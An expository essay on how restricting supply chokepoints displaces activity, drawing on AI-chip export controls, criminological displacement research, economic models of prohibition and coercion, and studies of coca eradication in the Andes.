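# Displacement effects when supply chokepoints are squeezed in controlled technologies

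## What displacement is and how a supply chokepoint works

When a government restricts a good, some of the activity that depends on it stops and some is displaced, meaning that it continues in another place, by another route or method, with another product or supplier, or among other people. A farmer who loses a coca field to the police can plant another in the next valley. But a chipmaker that loses access to ASML has no alternative supplier, because ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Governments target supply chokepoints like this one in the hope that little activity will move. Such a control may reduce the activity or shift it to people who are harder to see or less careful.

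### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with few suppliers and poor substitutes, where a control can restrict most of the supply. Edward Fishman, a former sanctions official at the US State Department, defined it similarly in an interview with Diggle and Bartholomew (2025), *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?*, and stressed that market share alone does not create a chokepoint. If one country sewed 90% of the world's clothing, a buyer that lost this supply could still start a T-shirt industry within a few months. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and Fishman expects that replacing this capacity would take many years.

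Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A single supplier gives 10,000 and four equal suppliers give 2,500. US competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for stages of the AI supply chain. Cloud computing scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, comes from three firms and scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. ASML's machines score 10,000. The index measures concentration among firms, but governments impose controls, so the number of countries that must agree to a restriction can matter more than the number of companies.

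A chokepoint's power also depends on time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists four factors besides market share: the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to qualify a new supplier, warehouse stocks, and the time it takes to build new capacity. All of these change, so a chokepoint can weaken. For example, China produces about 99% of the primary supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, but as Akimitsu notes, gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. Other countries lack the refineries but could build them.

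Akimitsu also shows why losing an input matters more than paying more for it. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost of the product by about θ%. Gallium makes up a tiny share of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise barely changes that cost, but a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it. The small share is also a problem for whoever imposes the control, because the buyer can afford to pay many times the normal price to anyone who offers a way around it.

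### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or weapons uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. BIS (2020) tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. A licence can be required even for a harmless item if the recipient is on a list of restricted parties, and may not be required for a sensitive item going to a close ally.

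The rules still apply to a good after its first sale, covering both re-export, which is shipment from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a country. Otherwise a control would be easy to defeat by transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. Transshipment is often legal, but it becomes part of diversion when a legally sold good ends up with a user or in a destination that the control forbids.

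BIS keeps several lists of parties that call for caution. The Entity List names people, companies and addresses that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A transaction that includes any of them can require a licence. Other lists include the Denied Persons List, for those who have lost their export privileges, and the Unverified List, for those whom officials could not confirm as end users in earlier transactions. Each list covers only the parties it names, which is one reason controls also depend on destination and use.

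The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows regulators trying to anticipate displacement. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that serves certain foreign customers on a large scale. These customers are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through remote access, which is the use of chips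 over a network without owning them. The rule therefore addresses both a change of method, remote access, and a change of route, diversion through other countries. It is evidence that officials feared both, but it does not show how much compute, or processing power for AI, had moved by either.

### Kinds of displacement

Criminologists developed the vocabulary of displacement in response to critics who argued that locks, cameras and patrols only move crime elsewhere. In 1976, Thomas Reppetto distinguished five kinds of displacement: territorial, temporal, tactical, target and functional. Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, extended the scheme to the drug trade and doubled the number of kinds. One addition is the replacement of offenders, as when a new courier takes over from one the police have arrested. In another, a shortage raises the market price, which attracts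 producers who may live on another continent and have no link to the people under pressure.

Supply chains add another category of displacement, which is switching suppliers. Unlike a burglar, a buyer of controlled goods needs a supplier, and may find a new one without changing anything else.

| Kind | What changes | Example in a controlled trade |
|---|---|---|
| Place (Reppetto's "territorial") | Location or route | Goods pass through a third country |
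| Time ("temporal") | When the activity happens | Buyers stock up before a rule takes effect |
| Method ("tactical") | How people do it | A company rents chips instead of buying them |
| Product ("target") | Which good they seek | A buyer settles for a chip below the legal limit |
| Activity ("functional") | The kind of activity | A trafficker switches to a different drug |
| Supplier | Who provides the good | A country replaces imports with home production |
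| Actor | Who carries on the activity | A new group takes over from one that has closed |

A buyer may combine these kinds of displacement by changing supplier, route and product in a single purchase. Hesseling's 1994 review, *Displacement*, found that more than 40% of the evaluations it covered had looked at several kinds at once. Such combinations make displacement hard to rule out. The criminologist Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, imagined burglars who respond to a crackdown by switching to different crimes, some to robbery and others to cheque fraud or drug dealing. Even total displacement of this kind would be undetectable amid the normal variation in crime rates.

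### The displacement rate and the balloon

The displacement rate puts a number on the movement:

displacement rate = increase elsewhere that the control causes ÷ reduction at the target that the control causes

Climate economists use the same ratio to measure "carbon leakage". The 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the fall inside those countries. If a control removes 100 shipments from one route and 40 reappear on others, the displacement rate is 0.4 and the net reduction is 60. A rate of 1 means that all the shipments moved to other routes, and a rate above 1 means that the control increased the total.

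In drug policy, displacement is usually compared to a balloon that bulges in one place when squeezed in another. Windle and Farrell object that because the air in a balloon stays constant, the metaphor assumes a displacement rate of 1, which would make enforcement futile. At any lower rate, some reduction remains. They add that relocation is difficult. Traffickers presumably chose their first location because it suited them best, and those whom the police push out face longer routes, delays and the need for new contacts. Some will quit, others will continue with difficulty at a lower level, and the rest will reorganise at considerable expense.

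Windle and Farrell cite a 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention. The review found no displacement in 68 of them, and where displacement did occur, it was never complete. Guerette's slides, *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, report displacement of crime between places in 23% of 272 tests.

That is good evidence against treating total displacement as the normal case, but it is a weak guide to what happens in a supply chain. Most of this research concerns offences like burglary and vandalism in small areas, and Hesseling reports that several researchers consider drug dealing, which is a market, extremely prone to displacement. In some evaluations in Hesseling's older sample, researchers did judge that displacement had offset the gain. From 1971 every new car in England had to have a steering lock. New cars' share of thefts fell to a third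 of its former level, while the risk to older cars without locks almost doubled. The control covered only new cars and left many unprotected ones in circulation, as happens whenever a government restricts sales of something people already own.

The quality of the substitutes explains much of the difference. Motorcycle thefts in Germany fell after the authorities began fining riders without helmets, because a thief without a helmet now stood out. Car thefts rose only slightly, and bicycle thefts fell. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither was as thrilling as a motorcycle, that cars were harder to steal, and that bicycles were a worse way to get around.

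### Diffusion of benefits

A control can also reduce activity it does not target. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for this in 1994 and defined it as the spread of an intervention's good effects beyond the places, people, offences or times it covers. It corresponds to a negative displacement rate. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the fleet. The children responsible did not know which buses had cameras.

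Clarke and Weisburd call that mechanism deterrence, in which people overestimate the risk of getting caught. They distinguish it from discouragement, in which the effort no longer seems worth the reward. On one British housing estate, removing coin-fed gas and electricity meters from previously burgled homes reduced burglary across the whole estate, because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

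Something similar happens in trade. In Fishman's account of the US campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, the Treasury official Stuart Levey showed foreign banks intelligence on how Iran was using them. Nine out of ten cut their ties because they feared for their reputations, before any threat to cut them off from the dollar. Not every such withdrawal may be a benefit, because a bank or shipper that drops a whole country also drops the lawful customers in it.

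### Less visible and less safe

Critics of controls often argue that the supply that survives is worse, which a displacement rate cannot show because it counts all units equally. Windle and Farrell quote Seccombe's 1995 study of opium control in Pakistan, which concluded that efforts to cut supply promote more dangerous forms of drugs. They dispute the general pessimism of such work but do not examine the details of Seccombe's case.

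The complaint is that an activity becomes both less visible and less safe. It becomes less visible when it leaves fewer records or faces fewer inspections or disclosures, and less safe when the people doing it take weaker precautions or make a more harmful product. Either can happen without the other, as two of Hesseling's cases show. During a campaign in Plymouth to get drivers to lock their cars, the total number of car crimes did not change significantly, but some seem to have shifted to the early hours of the morning, when the same offence was harder to see. In London, security screens in 1,300 post offices helped to cut robberies from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts increased, and in most of them robbers threatened staff with firearms through the screen, which was more frightening but no less visible.

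Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A missing record shows that observers have lost sight of something, but not how carefully anyone is handling it. A company that publishes everything can still get a poor safety test result.

Displacement cancels the gain when the harm done by each displaced unit of activity, relative to an original unit, equals one divided by the displacement rate. If the rate is 0.4, total harm rises only if each displaced unit does more than 2.5 times the harm of an original one. At a rate of 0.1, it would have to do more than ten times the harm. A low rate therefore leaves a wide margin for error in estimating how harmful the displaced activity is, while a rate near 1 leaves almost none.

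### The need for a counterfactual

The numerator and denominator of the displacement rate are both changes caused by the control, which nobody can observe directly because they depend on what would have happened without it. After a police campaign in Washington, recorded offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. Dividing the rise by the fall gives a rate of 0.45. But according to Hesseling's summary, the researchers concluded that no crime had moved to the suburbs, which would make the rate zero. The figures alone are not enough to determine which rate is correct, because suburban crime may have been rising anyway.

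A comparison group helps only if the control measure doesn't affect it, and both displacement and diffusion mean that it does. If theft moves from a guarded station to an unguarded one, a researcher who subtracts the change at one from the change at the other counts each displaced theft twice and exaggerates the effect. If the cameras deter thieves at both stations, the same subtraction hides the effect. Clarke and Weisburd cite a study of cameras in the London Underground that found less theft and robbery at nearby stations without cameras, which they take as possible diffusion. Hesseling cites another Underground study that found some displacement to such stations. The two findings are compatible if crime at the nearby stations fell, but by less than it would have without the cameras.

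Windle and Farrell go further with what they call the containment hypothesis, which holds that the drug trade has grown because of cheaper transport, freer borders and better farming, and would have grown more without enforcement. That may well be true, but they concede that the size of the trade without enforcement "cannot be known", and an argument that rests on an unknowable quantity can be used to excuse any control, however poor its record. Dávalos and Morales (2022) draw a more useful conclusion in *Diffusion of crime control benefits*, which is that researchers should test for displacement case by case without presuming whether it has occurred.

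Methods for studying displacement differ in what they can establish. Economic theory identifies the conditions that favour displacement, but estimating its size requires measurements of how buyers and sellers respond. Natural experiments, in which a control applies to some places or products but not others, come closest to measuring the rate of displacement, though only within the area researchers monitor. Case studies based on inspections, trials and interviews can show who moved, how and why, but not how common such moves were.

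Trade data cover whole economies. Researchers often use mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, and a gap between the two may mean diversion or careless bookkeeping. Studies of firms follow sales, output and research at companies that report them, so they tend to miss companies that don't. Court records supply names, dates and quantities, but only about people whom investigators caught. Safety tests come closest to measuring carelessness, but a developer who does badly on them may have done as badly before the control.

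## What economic theory predicts

When a government restricts one source of a good, buyers compete for what remains and the price rises. The higher price encourages other suppliers to produce more, and whatever they add is displaced activity. The amount of displacement depends on how easily those suppliers can expand and how badly buyers need the good.

### A market with two sources

A simple model with two sources, A and B, shows how these conditions combine. Its numbers are only illustrative. Each source supplies 0.5 × p^η, where p is the price and η (eta) is the elasticity of supply, so a 1% rise in price increases each source's supply by about η%. Buyers demand p^(−ε), where ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of demand, so a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity they buy by about ε%. Before the control, the price is 1, each source supplies 0.5, and buyers take the total of 1.

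The control halves what A supplies at every price, to 0.25 × p^η. B still supplies 0.5 × p^η, so the total is 0.75 × p^η. The price rises until supply equals demand:

0.75 × p^η = p^(−ε)

Collecting the powers of p on one side gives p^(η+ε) = 1/0.75, and therefore:

p = (1/0.75)^(1/(η+ε))

Suppose ε is 0.5 and η is 1, so the price rises by 21%. B's supply grows from 0.5 to 0.606, a gain of 0.106, while A's falls from 0.5 to 0.303, a loss of 0.197. A loses less than half of its supply because its remaining sellers also respond to the higher price. The displacement rate is 0.106 ÷ 0.197, or about 54%. The table gives the results for three values of η, with ε still at 0.5.

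| η | Rise in price | Displacement rate | Fall in total supply | Rise in B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51% | 19% | 19% | 64% |
| 1 | 21% | 54% | 9% | 47% |
| 3 | 9% | 78% | 4% | 39% |

When η is 0.2, B can barely expand, as at a chokepoint, so the control removes almost a fifth of total supply. When η is 3, B can expand as easily as a clothing industry might, so the control achieves little.

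B's revenue rises more when η is low, even though its sales volume rises less. With η at 0.2, B sells 9% more at a price 51% higher, while with η at 3 it sells 28% more at a price 9% higher. The tightest chokepoint therefore displaces the least at first but gives new suppliers the most to gain from entering. High prices do not guarantee entry, since a company that cannot build ASML's machines earns nothing from their high price, but they give investors and governments a reason to keep trying.

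This ranking holds only while ε is below 1, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. When ε equals 1, B's revenue rises by 33% whatever the value of η, and when ε is above 1, the ranking reverses.

Demand also affects displacement. In this model the displacement rate depends only on the ratio of η to ε, so it rises when buyers are less willing to cut back, just as it does when rival suppliers can expand more easily. If η is 0.2 but ε is only 0.1, the price rises to 2.6 times its old level and the displacement rate is again 54%. Even if a government chooses a stage with few rival suppliers, much of the trade can still move to them if buyers will pay almost any price.

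Supply elasticity (η) tends to rise over time as new factories open, and demand elasticity (ε) tends to rise as buyers learn to manage with less of the good. If both double, the price rise shrinks but the displacement rate stays the same. The displacement rate rises only if suppliers adapt faster than buyers.

### What buyers spend

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) analyzes how the effects of drug enforcement depend on the elasticity of demand, ε. In its basic model, competing suppliers earn just enough to cover their costs, including the costs of evasion and punishment. If ε is 0.5 and enforcement raises those costs by 10%, consumption falls by about 5% but total spending rises by about 5%. Suppliers spend all of that money on producing, hiding and moving the drug, so enforcement increases the resources used in the trade while reducing consumption.

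Estimates of the price elasticity of demand (ε) for illegal drugs centre on about 0.5, although Becker and colleagues consider none of them reliable. They calculate that if ε is 0.5, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to users, even before counting the cost of police and prisons.

The result needs adjusting for export controls because they target particular buyers, whereas the government in the drug model wants everyone to consume less. The relevant ε is therefore the targeted buyers' response to price. A buyer with a fixed budget has an ε of exactly 1, because each price rise forces a proportional cut in purchases. A weapons programme that can always get more money has an ε near zero. A control may hardly reduce how much such a programme obtains, though it will raise the programme's spending.

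### The risk premium

Enforcement raises prices partly because suppliers want extra money, called a risk premium, for risking prison or violence. Miners similarly earn more than construction workers who do similar work above ground. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out this idea in 1986, and Caulkins and Reuter updated it in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). Caulkins and Reuter estimated that in 1990, compensation for the risk of prison made up 24% of the cost of cocaine and compensation for physical risk another 33%, while the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1%. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but smuggling added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine.

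Prices in the United States fell as enforcement got tougher, although on this theory they should have risen further. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of incarceration was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price was only a quarter as high. To explain this, they suggest that dealers may be slow to notice longer sentences, and that those who leave prison with a criminal record have few other ways to earn a living. They also suggest that the trade may have become less violent, which would reduce the premium for physical risk.

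In their review *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) concluded that prohibition itself keeps prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that extra enforcement raises them further. The studies are few and have serious problems, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the evidence suggests that most of the price increase comes from prohibition itself.

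New markets may be an exception. In a small market, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and police can concentrate on a handful of dealers. If the market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that preventing a mass market is easier than shrinking one, but they concede that this is hard to prove, because a market that never grew attracts little attention and leaves poor data.

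The effect of a risk premium also depends on where in the supply chain it falls. Caulkins and Reuter imagine that better border enforcement raises the import price of a kilogram of heroin from $50,000 to $75,000, when the street price is $500,000. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by about 5%. If dealers' other costs, such as theft, grow with the value of what they carry, it could rise by 50%. The available data do not show which account is right. If the first is right, raising the import price barely affects the street price, just as raising the price of gallium barely affects the price of a chip.

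### Who stays in a restricted market

A control also changes who does the selling. Becker and colleagues write the expected cost of delivering one unit of an illegal good as:

(c + A)(1 + v) + vF

Here c is the ordinary cost of production, A is spending on avoiding detection, and F is the penalty per unit. The odds of capture, v, are the chance of getting caught divided by the chance of escaping. If police seize one shipment in three, v is 0.5, and a supplier must send 1.5 units for each one that arrives.

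As an invented example, suppose two sellers both face a v of 0.25 and spend nothing on avoidance. An established company makes the good for 100 but would lose 400 if caught, because it has lawful customers and a reputation. A smuggler makes it for 130 but would lose only 40. In a legal market, the company undercuts the smuggler. Under the control, the company's expected cost is 225 and the smuggler's is 172.5, so the less efficient producer takes over. Becker and colleagues describe the same change under US alcohol Prohibition, when most legal brewers and distillers left the trade and were replaced by firms that were better at supplying illegal bars and bribing the police.

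The people who stay in a restricted market are those who expect to lose least by breaking the rule. They may be good at hiding, have no lawful business to lose, be too poor to pay a fine, or live beyond the reach of the law. Because courts will not enforce their contracts, people who can enforce agreements with threats also have an advantage.

Selection for evasion makes the trade less visible because it rewards concealment. Its effect on safety is less certain. A seller with no reputation to protect may have little reason to prevent accidents, but a smuggler who depends on repeat customers may be careful, and a foreign state laboratory can ignore another country's export law while following strict safety rules of its own. This selection does not occur when production moves to a country that never adopted the control, because suppliers there break no rule.

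Enforcement can strengthen the selection for capable evaders. Becker and colleagues advise governments to concentrate on marginal producers, who are close to quitting and often small, young and financially weak. Penalising them raises the price and cuts consumption, whereas penalising the most efficient suppliers mainly reduces their profits. This makes sense if the only aim is to reduce total consumption, but it leaves the most capable evaders in business. A government that worries about who remains might target the most efficient suppliers instead.

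### The iron law of prohibition

In 1986 the economist Richard Cowan proposed an "iron law" of drug prohibition, which holds that drugs become more potent as enforcement becomes more intense. FEE, an American free-market organisation, explains it with a 1964 result by the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen. Suppose a package of a weak drug costs $10 and a package of a strong one $30. If smuggling adds $20 to every package, the prices become $30 and $50. The strong drug now costs only 1.7 times as much as the weak one, down from three times, so buyers shift towards it.

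The standard example is Prohibition, when drinkers moved from beer and wine to spirits. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) cites data suggesting that the potency of alcohol rose by 150%. Supporters of the iron law argue that the same process occurred when fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, replaced heroin.

The law should fail if smuggling multiplies the price of each package instead of adding a fixed sum. If the price doubles, the two drugs cost $20 and $60, and the strong one is still three times as expensive, so enforcement gives buyers no new reason to prefer it. The law should also fail if penalties rise in proportion to strength, or if a product is already so compact that extra bulk hardly matters. Caulkins told Undark that much of the fentanyl entering the United States comes in 120-milligram pills containing about two milligrams of the drug. If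 traffickers needed to save space, he argued, they would press the pills after crossing the border.

Caulkins adds that strict enforcement sometimes lowers purity. Keith Humphreys, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford University, points out that cannabis has grown stronger in the United States even as many states have legalised it, so a rise in potency does not prove that enforcement caused it. The "law" is better seen as a tendency that appears when bulkier goods make enforcement harder to evade. An export control that applies only above a performance threshold can have the opposite effect, because it makes more powerful products riskier to trade.

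### When the target is a state

A state that loses access to a good can subsidise an entire industry to replace it, which smugglers cannot do. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states come to depend on foreign suppliers. Networks such as payment systems concentrate around a few hubs because each user gains from joining the system that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or collect information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The oil market is too diversified to have such a single point of control.

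Using the chokepoint effect can weaken the panopticon effect, because users who leave a hub after a cut-off, or for fear of one, also escape surveillance through it. Farrell and Newman expect targets to insulate themselves, and note that a US ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE appears to have made China reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They think change could come faster if US allies defected, because those allies control some hubs and could build alternatives to others. Their theory does not predict exactly what any country will do.

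*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a similar argument mathematically. A target accepts a powerful country's demands only if complying leaves it better off than losing access to that country's goods. The target can strengthen its position in advance by subsidising a home alternative or restricting imports, even if the home product is worse. In the simplest version of the model, every target cuts itself off completely, and all of them end up worse off than if no country had coercive power. The powerful country can therefore gain by credibly promising restraint.

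The model also shows why a small alternative can matter so much. When the powerful country withholds its supplies, the price index of the target's imports in that sector rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here ω is the share of those imports that the powerful country controls, and σ measures how easily the buyer can switch between foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for financial services, so import prices rise about 19-fold if ω is 90% and about eightfold if it is 80%. For other goods and services, with σ at 6, the increases are only 58% and 38%. A modest new supplier therefore protects the target most where switching is hardest. These price increases greatly overstate the target's actual loss, because it can turn to home suppliers and may spend little on the imports. The estimates also depend on σ, which is hard to measure.

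In the two-source model, a new supplier enters only if the price justifies it. A government that values security may pay for a supplier that would lose money in an ordinary market, so domestic substitution can go further than prices alone would justify. An actual ban strengthens this incentive because the target has already lost access. Continued sales can weaken it, and Clayton and colleagues argue that a powerful country may want to keep its exports cheap to discourage others from developing alternatives.

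The powerful country also has to decide whether to pressure firms or their government. To stop sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, for example, the United States could press ASML or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) finds an advantage in pressing firms when the aim is to make them abandon a rival technology that becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives up the technology makes it less attractive to the others, but does not take that effect into account. Pressure on some firms can therefore lead others to give it up too, which is a diffusion of benefits. A government would take the wider loss into account and resist harder, but it can also change the behaviour of firms that the powerful country cannot press directly.

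### Predictions that evidence can test

Soon after a control takes effect at a true chokepoint, prices should rise sharply and little supply should shift to other producers. Over the following years, new suppliers should appear, and the fall in total supply should shrink if suppliers adapt faster than buyers do. If prices stay high for years and no new suppliers enter the market, the obstacle is probably knowledge or access to equipment, not money. Rapid displacement would mean either that rivals could expand after all or that buyers were unusually desperate.

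Broader coverage should reduce displacement. In the two-source model, halving B's supply as well as A's would reduce total supply by 39% instead of 19% when η is 0.2, and by 9% instead of 4% when η is 3. No uncontrolled seller would collect the higher price, either. But the theory of coercion implies that this advantage may fade, because a broader control gives more countries a reason to build alternatives. Controls that cover close substitutes and neighbouring countries should therefore appear most effective in studies that cover a short period.

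Theory predicts that companies with large lawful businesses will leave the illegal trade first and that their replacements will be harder to trace. If established companies dominate the illegal trade, either the penalties are too small to deter them or this selection argument is wrong. Testing whether the newcomers are more careless requires comparing them with the suppliers they replaced.

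## Natural experiments with drug crops and trafficking routes

Drug crops provide the best measurements of displacement because satellites can photograph them, unlike smuggled goods in a warehouse. Every year the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) uses images of the whole of Colombia to map its crop of coca, the shrub from which traffickers make cocaine. Analysts identify coca fields with 87% to 90% accuracy, according to *Is there a balloon effect?* (Dávalos and Morales, 2019), and then correct for cloud cover and for eradication during the year. Colombian police also used GPS to record where each spraying plane opened its valves. Researchers can therefore compare how growers in hundreds of places responded when spraying began or stopped at a known time or border.

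### Coca in three countries

Studies of whole countries tend to find displacement. Rouse and Arce (2006), in *The Drug-Laden Balloon*, used data for 1980–2001 to estimate how US military aid affected coca growing in Bolivia, Peru and Colombia. After controlling for other factors, they found that coca production fell in Bolivia and Peru and rose in Colombia, while the total did not change. A displacement rate of 1 would produce this pattern, but Colombia's crop may also have grown for other reasons. Arce and Reales (2006), in *Violencia política, asistencia militar de Estados Unidos y producción de coca*, attribute the weak effect of US aid in Colombia to political violence. That violence could have encouraged coca growing there regardless of what happened in Peru and Bolivia.

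*Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)*, a later study by Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, estimated how closely coca growing in Colombia, Bolivia and Peru was linked. It jointly fitted one equation for each country, relating its coca area to the US street price of cocaine, eradication, major policy changes and the coca area in the other two countries. When the other two countries' combined area fell by 1%, the area rose by 1.06% in Colombia, 0.84% in Bolivia and 1.33% in Peru. The study concludes that the net effect of eradication in any one country tended towards zero.

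The three crops differed greatly in size, so these percentages do not support that conclusion. In 2000, Colombia had 163,300 hectares of coca, Peru 43,400 and Bolivia 14,600. A 1% fall in Colombia and Bolivia would have removed 1,779 hectares, while a 1.33% rise in Peru would have added about 580, a displacement rate of about 0.33. But a 1% fall in Peru and Bolivia would have removed 580 hectares, while a 1.06% rise in Colombia would have added about 1,730, a rate of about 3. The estimates also rest on only 19 years of data, and the method does not correct for each country's crop being both a cause and an effect in the model.

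Changes in the area planted with coca suggest that displacement varied. Between 1990 and 2000, cultivation fell by 113,600 hectares in Peru and Bolivia and grew by 123,200 in Colombia. Over the next decade, the United States and Colombia carried out Plan Colombia, a large military and anti-drug programme. Cultivation fell by 101,300 hectares in Colombia and grew by 34,100 in Peru and Bolivia. If Colombian enforcement fully caused both changes, it displaced 0.34 hectares for every hectare lost in Colombia. However, some of Bolivia's growth was due to domestic policy, as the government of Evo Morales planned to let farmers keep 20,000 hectares of coca.

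### Coca among neighbours

A dispute between Colombia and Ecuador created a better test. Ecuador complained that herbicide from Colombian planes was harming people and crops on its side of the border, and Colombia promised not to spray within 10 km of it from the start of 2006. Colombia broke the promise later that year but stopped spraying the strip completely in 2008, when Ecuador sued at the International Court of Justice. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, 2017) compares one-kilometre squares just inside and just outside the no-spray strip. Before 2006, neither spraying nor coca growing changed abruptly at the 10 km line.

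After 2006, planes were about 10 percentage points more likely to spray a square outside the strip than one inside it in a given year, and the squares outside had about 0.3 hectares less coca. A second method, which compared changes over time in the strip and in the next 10 km, found a difference of about 0.22 hectares. Mejía and colleagues calculate that spraying one more hectare reduced coca growing by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares. Even at the higher figure, the two governments had to spray about 33 hectares to remove one hectare of coca for a year, at a joint cost of about $79,200.

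The effect may have been still smaller, because the comparison double-counts any coca that farmers moved into the strip. Mejía and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They found no effect on the number of squares in the strip that contained coca, which would have risen if farmers had cleared new land there. Farmers could still have expanded fields in squares that already had coca, or moved across the border into Ecuador, which the data do not cover.

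Dávalos and Morales looked for displacement across all of Colombia, using annual data for 1,116 municipalities from 2001 to 2010. Their model allowed new coca in one municipality to depend on spraying there and on both spraying and new coca in neighbouring municipalities. Each extra hectare sprayed from the air reduced new coca the following year by 0.08 hectares in the same municipality and by 0.03 hectares in neighbouring ones. Because coca also fell in neighbouring municipalities, the displacement rate was negative, at about −0.4, which is known as diffusion of benefits. Dávalos and Morales suggest that growers saw their neighbours lose crops and feared they would be next. Pulling up coca by hand had no measurable effect in the same municipality or in neighbouring ones.

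This evidence of diffusion is weaker than the headline result suggests. New coca tends to rise and fall together in neighbouring municipalities. Once the model accounts for this, more spraying in neighbouring municipalities is associated with slightly more new coca, and the overall benefit to neighbours appears only when the model combines the two patterns. The statistical tests also did not reject a simpler model in which spraying has no effect on neighbours. Dávalos and Morales set that model aside because it assumes there are no spillovers. Their 2022 article used a different spatial model and again found diffusion.

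One of their results looks more like displacement. After Colombia allowed spraying inside natural parks in 2005, new coca rose by about 43 hectares in municipalities next to those with parks. Growers may have left the parks for land nearby, but the estimate compares periods before and after the law changed, so other changes in those areas after 2005 could also explain the increase.

### Why neighbours and countries can differ

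Spraying coca in one area can reduce growing nearby while moving it to another country. It frightens growers who see the planes or hear about them, but buyers who lose their supply can look much further away. In a hypothetical example, spraying removes 100 hectares in one Colombian municipality, and frightened growers next door abandon another 40. The shortage raises the price, and farmers in Peru plant 70 hectares. Researchers who compare Colombian municipalities would find a displacement rate of −40 ÷ 100, or −0.4, while those who compare the two countries would find 70 ÷ 140, or 0.5.

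Dávalos and Morales could not have detected that movement. Their data stop at Colombia's border, and their model removes any change that affects all municipalities equally in a given year. This prevents national trends from distorting the comparison, but it also removes the effect of a higher coca price that leads farmers throughout Colombia to plant more. Country-level studies include these wider effects, but with only three countries it is hard to separate the effects of enforcement from those of wars, elections and crop disease.

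### The air bridge from Peru

In the 1980s and early 1990s, most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers bought coca paste there and flew it home in small planes to make cocaine. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, reconstructed the US campaign to break this "air bridge" by giving Andean security forces intelligence on suspicious flights. The campaign intensified in 1995, when Peru's air force was shooting down planes that refused to land. It ended in 2001 after Peru shot down a plane carrying an American missionary family, killing a woman and her infant daughter.

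As the risk premium rose, pilots' fees for flying a load across the border increased from about $30,000 in 1994 to about $180,000 in 1997. If a pilot has a 12% chance of interception on each flight, the chance of completing six flights is only 46%.

Coca growing shifted from Peru to Colombia in the late 1990s. By US estimates, Peru's crop fell from 115,300 hectares in 1995 to 34,100 in 2000, while Colombia's grew from 50,900 to 136,200. Colombia's increase was about as large as Peru's decrease, but the figures are uncertain because farmers hide coca among legal crops and clouds obscure some fields. UNODC's figure for Colombia in 2000 is 27,000 hectares higher than the US estimate.

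The price of a kilogram of coca leaf in Peru's main growing valley fell from $3 to $0.40 between January and September 1995, even though a fungus had destroyed about 30% of the coca there. The smaller crop should have raised prices, so the fall suggests that growers were losing their buyers. Interdiction kept some buyers away, but so did the arrest that year of the leaders of the Cali cartel, then Colombia's most powerful trafficking group. The case for interdiction as a cause is stronger because smuggling flights reportedly increased sharply when Peru suspended shoot-downs for more than a month in late 1995.

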